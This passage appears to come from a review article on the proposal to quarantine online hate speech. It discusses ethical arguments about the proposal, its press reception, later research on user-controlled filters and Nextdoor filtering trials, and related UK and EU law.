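Reddit's quarantine raises a similar problem. In September 2018, Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, a forum with more than 400,000 subscribers and many posts that demeaned women. This kept the forum's posts out of the site's general feed and made visitors click through a warning. Carlson and Cousineau applied six guidelines from earlier work on media ethics to the case. Respect for users' dignity, concern for marginalised groups and setting aside Reddit's own financial interest all favoured removing the forum. The duty to look after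 democratic debate favoured leaving it alone, while transparency and Reddit's stated values did not settle the matter. Carlson and Cousineau concluded that Reddit should remove the forum, and added that the quarantine let the company keep the forum's users, and the advertising revenue they bring, while appearing to denounce it.

That conclusion depends on giving dignity more weight than open debate, and the guidelines do not say how to weigh them. The case also differs from Kenworthy's, because Reddit isolated a forum whose members wanted to read its posts. The women the posts demeaned had no messages to accept or refuse. The analysis is a good argument against relying on warnings when hatred circulates among people who enjoy it, but it has little bearing on abuse sent to a target.

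### The case against bans

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, opposes all hate speech laws. In his view, a government has less right to enforce a law against people it did not allow to speak against that law. Banning racist speech therefore leaves "a deficit in legitimacy" in laws that racists would have opposed, such as those against discrimination. He does not claim that this entitles anyone to rebel, but he denies that a government may impose its own view of human dignity on citizens who reject it. For example, he found the popular belief that atheists cannot be trusted deeply offensive, because it denied his status as a moral agent, yet he thought he had no right to stop people from expressing it.

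Waldron answers that the loss of legitimacy is vanishingly small if the laws have enough safeguards, and that the laws should cover only matters a society has settled, such as race. Dworkin doubts that such matters are settled, and thought they seemed less so in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States than they had decades earlier. He also notes that people who hope to win support rarely compare others to vermin, and instead say that all Muslims are terrorists or that immigrants should go back where they came from. To have much effect, a law has to cover statements like these, which are much closer to ordinary political argument, and the designers of a classifier would face the same difficulty.

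Dworkin objects to coercion by governments, so his argument does not directly count against a quarantine that a private platform adopts. It even supports part of the proposal, because he held that individuals, unlike governments, need not show everyone equal concern, and a recipient who declines to read a message takes nothing away from public debate. However, a veto over a public message can diminish that debate, and a government that required platforms to offer such a veto would be partly responsible for the loss. The government could not easily defend the requirement as a mere delay, because Dworkin accepts limits on the time and place of demonstrations only if they apply regardless of the demonstrators' message, and a quarantine holds a message because of its content.

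## How was the paper received, and what has later research shown?

### Press coverage

The University of Cambridge publicised the article in a press release on 17 December 2019, two months after it was published. The BBC programme *Digital Planet* discussed it and the *i* newspaper ran a feature, according to tweets collected by Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research. In its tweet about the feature, CRASSH called the work "software that can quarantine hate speech", although the article presents no working system.

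The release had encouraged this impression by quoting Tomalin on what "our system will flag", as if the system were nearly ready, though it also gave early 2020 as the target for a prototype. *UK academics set to launch 'virus' software for online 'hate speech'*, from the conservative site Campus Reform, went further and tied the launch to the American election of November 2020. Below the headline, it was more careful, saying that users would see the quarantine by then only if the prototype worked and the major platforms adopted it. In May 2020, in CRASSH's *Tackling the problem of online hate speech*, Tomalin and Ullmann presented Foong's demonstration app rather than a finished product.

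Campus Reform also wrote that the software would evaluate everything a sender had ever posted, whereas Ullmann had said only that posting histories could help improve the classification. Though hostile to the proposal, the article omitted the feature most open to the charge of censorship, which was that a recipient's refusal could keep a message from everyone else. It presented the recipient's decision as a choice about what to view.

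A critic on Twitter called the proposal an "upload filter", a loaded term in Germany, where people had protested earlier that year against EU copyright rules that they expected to require such filters. He added that German has a word for people who like the idea, *Fachidiot*, meaning a specialist who can't see beyond their own field. His comment was the most retweeted in Altmetric's list. The label is partly right. Both a quarantine and an upload filter check messages before they appear, but an upload filter normally blocks them without asking the recipient.

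The article attracted little attention on social media. By April 2024, Altmetric had found 22 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had shared it.

### How other researchers took it up

In their survey of the ethics of detecting abuse, Kiritchenko and colleagues, computer scientists at the National Research Council Canada, recommend quarantining as a flexible alternative to either deleting a post or showing it to everyone. They argue that when platforms have only those two options, companies can abuse that power. They say human moderators should still deal quickly with content that is explicitly and severely offensive or illegal. That would leave the quarantine with subtler abuse, which they describe as very hard to detect automatically.

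Kiritchenko and colleagues also adjust the design so that an alert could show the estimated severity of a message and the classifier's confidence separately, along with the sender's history of abuse. Perspective API's developers instead calibrate its score to estimate what percentage of people would find a comment toxic. If the Hate O'Meter were calibrated this way, a reading of 0.7 would mean that about seven in ten readers would find the message toxic. Users could understand that more easily, but it would still not measure severity, since nearly everyone might find both a crude insult and a death threat toxic.

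In the survey's account of quarantining public messages, each user decides whether to see the message. Kiritchenko and colleagues do not say whether this would replace the recipient's veto over whether others see it. They accept without further argument that quarantining does not invade the sender's freedom of speech, but they note that long delays from reviewing messages before they appear can frustrate people and disrupt a conversation. Neither they nor Carlson and Cousineau, who were more critical of the proposal, tested a quarantine.

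Ullmann and Tomalin have since worked together on counterspeech, which means replying to hate speech, for example by correcting it, mocking it or warning its author of the consequences. They had already written in the 2019 article that counterspeech could reduce the harm of a hateful message, but that it would be far better to intercept the message before anyone read it. Tomalin also published an article on online friction in 2023.

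It is hard to combine quarantine with replies to hate speech, because if a recipient refuses a message and it never appears, nobody else can answer it. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that replies from targets and bystanders have sometimes led offenders to recant and apologise, and refusing a message can remove that chance. Targets who want to reply could still let the message through first.

### Do recipients want to decide for themselves?

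Research on personal moderation, which lets each user set what is filtered from their own view, suggests that many people want this kind of control. *Take the Power Back*, by Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026), cites a nationally representative survey of 984 American adults in which Jhaver and Zhang found that people preferred such tools to moderation by the platform for content that violates norms. But because personal moderation leaves a message visible to everyone else, the survey doesn't show that people support a veto over what others read.

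Luther and colleagues recruited people who were more likely to need protection, activists living in Germany who had experienced hate speech. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer several rounds of questions and see the group's answers between rounds. The researchers asked the activists to design a moderation tool for an app like Instagram, and 40 completed all three rounds. By the last round, all 40 considered control over comments in general important, and 92.5% said the same about comments on their own posts.

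The activists most wanted to choose whether the app removed detected hate speech, blurred it, hid it behind a warning or moved it to a "review later" folder. This feature ranked first for comments in general, comments on one's own posts, short videos and direct messages. It ranked second for the home feed, behind the ability to tell hate speech from replies that challenge it.

Blurring and the "review later" folder are both close to a quarantine, but the ranking supports the proposal less than it seems to. The researchers had suggested the feature themselves and offered all four responses as one item, so we can't tell how many activists preferred holding a message to removing it. Participants suggested a feature closer to the veto, approving comments on their own posts before they appeared. About 71% considered it important, but it ranked only sixth of nine in the end. The researchers had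 also told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were feasible, and nobody had to review a folder of abusive messages.

Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, interviewed 23 disabled social media users and then, in small groups, showed them mock-ups of possible filters. Most participants preferred to choose which types of abuse to filter, much as in Ullmann and Tomalin's Elective Method. They were less keen on an intensity slider, which is how the University of Cambridge release suggested users might set the Hate O'Meter. One participant said that "mildly ableist" sounded like a joke, like asking someone who had been punched in the face whether it was a mild punch. Another found patronising comments more draining than open hate speech, because he could block openly hateful people but felt he had to educate patronising ones. A scale from harmless to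 extremely harmful would probably rank open hate speech as worse.

Most participants also liked content warnings and preferred them to having AI rewrite an insult in milder words, which several found patronising. They disagreed about how much a warning should reveal. Naming the type of abuse helped some people decide whether to look and made them trust the software more, while others feared that the label itself would upset them. The alert in the Kenworthy example always names the type, but it would be easy to let users turn that off.

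### Do people leave the message unread?

A warning spares people from reading abuse only if they don't open the hidden message. Most participants in the study by Heung and colleagues admitted that they would find a button to view the original comment too tempting, and one expected to press it about 80% of the time. Besides curiosity, some wanted to know what people were saying about them on their own pages, or worried that a filter would hide a death threat.

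People behaved very differently on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report a trial in which the site hid offensive comments by default but gave members a switch to show them. Members used the switch in under 1% of the cases in which it appeared. However, it applied to a whole discussion, and the site did not tell members if a hidden comment was about them. Kenworthy learns from a quarantine alert that a particular person has sent him homophobic abuse, which gives him much more reason to look. The behaviour of people who receive such alerts is probably somewhere between these two results, but neither study shows where.

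It is also uncertain how much a warning helps people who do read the message. Luther and colleagues cite earlier work in which content warnings had limited effect, and suggest that letting people customise warnings could help. Neither their study nor the one by Heung and colleagues measured distress.

Some of the disabled users thought a private filter did too little, because other people could still read the abuse and join in. They wanted the settings to apply to everyone's view, which gives some support to letting a recipient's refusal block a message altogether. But they also wanted the platform to enforce rules against ableism, and a few wanted it to suspend offenders. A quarantine would leave much of that work to the users.

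### Does it change what senders do?

Ullmann and Tomalin suggested that the nuisance of repeated alerts might deter people from sending hate speech. The two largest experiments on filtering, which Grüning and Katsaros ran with Nextdoor, each had 100,000 users. Both experiments hid offensive content from half the users and showed the other half everything.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and the company's own software had scored it as likely to be removed. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, because many people read a comment before anybody reported it. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Perspective API scored posts and comments almost as soon as members had written them, and the test group's news feed left out anything that scored at least 0.70. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

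This supports Ullmann and Tomalin's argument against waiting for complaints. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the first trial counted comments that members reported and the second counted posts that the software flagged. The 95% means that the filter hid nearly all the posts it was designed to hide, not that the software found 95% of the posts that people would consider offensive.

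Neither filter had a detectable effect on how often people visited the site, how much they read or how much they posted. People also did not write less offensive content, although the trials were large enough to detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Grüning and Katsaros think the likely explanation is that the site did not tell authors it had hidden anything.

That may be right, but the trials are not a good test of it. They assigned the filter to readers, and it hid an author's offensive posts from the test group whichever group the author was in. The trials therefore tested whether people who see less abuse write less of it, not whether authors behave better when their own posts are hidden. There was also very little abuse to hide: in the second trial, members without the filter saw an average of 0.085 offensive posts over 60 days, or about one for every twelve members. Someone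 facing a campaign of abuse would notice a much bigger difference.

The results are mostly good news for platforms, because they suggest that hiding offensive posts does not drive users away. A quarantine might be riskier, because it interrupts people with alerts and delays their messages, whereas Nextdoor's filter worked silently.

Two earlier studies that Grüning and Katsaros summarise give more evidence about the people who write posts. On Facebook, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that people were less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one of theirs and notified them. Hiding a comment without notice had no significant effect. On Twitter, Katsaros and colleagues ran a large randomised trial of a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. People who saw the prompt sent fewer of those replies and later posted fewer offensive tweets.

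The prompt closely resembles the sender's warning in Tomalin's magazine article, and the trial is the best evidence that this part of the proposal could work. But recipients played no part in the trial, so it can't show how senders would react to having a message refused. Some might give up, and others might rephrase the insult until the classifier missed it. A prompt also seems more likely to stop someone who has lost their temper than someone who has set out to hurt Kenworthy, who can simply confirm that they want to send the message.

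Friction can also work without a classifier. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe a change to the online game *League of Legends* that required players to opt in before they could chat with the opposing team. Negative conversations became less common and positive ones more common. Nobody had to decide which messages were abusive, so there were no false positives. However, the method suits a game that people can play without chatting better than a site meant mainly for conversation.

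Reddit's quarantine shares a name with the proposal but applies to entire forums instead of single messages. Copland, in *Reddit quarantined*, found that quarantining two misogynistic forums, r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels, isolated them from the rest of the site but did not reduce the level of hateful material inside them. *X under Musk's leadership* cites research in which quarantines reduced activity in problematic forums. Both findings could be true, since a forum can have fewer posts without the remaining posts becoming milder.

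Bans seem to have reduced hate speech more. After Reddit banned several prominent forums in 2015, the users who stayed on the site posted less of it, according to a study that Grüning and Katsaros cite. In a case like that of the two neo-Nazis, then, the quarantine's warning might keep other people away, but there is little reason to expect it to change the neo-Nazis themselves.

### Similar tools and the law

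Platforms already offer parts of what Ullmann and Tomalin proposed. Instagram lets users filter comments and message requests containing words they choose. On Twitch, a livestreaming site, the AutoMod tool lets streamers filter by category, such as discrimination and slurs or profanity, which resembles the Elective Method. FilterBuddy, a tool made by researchers, generates spelling variants of blocked words and lets users share their lists, which saves some of the work that Heung and colleagues' participants complained about. These tools usually hide messages without an alert, so users may not know there was anything to check.

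YouTube comes closer to a quarantine. Since before Ullmann and Tomalin's article, it has let channel owners hold potentially inappropriate comments for review, so someone in Kenworthy's position could keep them off his own channel. The proposal would add an alert describing the hidden message and extend the system to other kinds of messages and other readers.

Laws have also begun to regulate how platforms hide content and what control they give users. Grüning and Katsaros note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify authors whose content they remove or demote. A platform that quarantined messages in the EU might therefore have to notify the senders, which the Bipartite Method would do anyway.

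The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 grew out of the white paper that Ullmann and Tomalin discussed in 2019. As passed, it requires services in its top category, meant for the largest platforms, to offer adults optional tools for controlling certain kinds of legal content. These include abuse that targets people's race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability, and content that incites hatred on those grounds. The tools must either make users less likely to encounter such content or alert them to it. A platform could meet this duty with something like the Elective Method, or with an ordinary filter that never tells users what it has hidden. The duty does not require platforms to let recipients stop a message from reaching anyone else.
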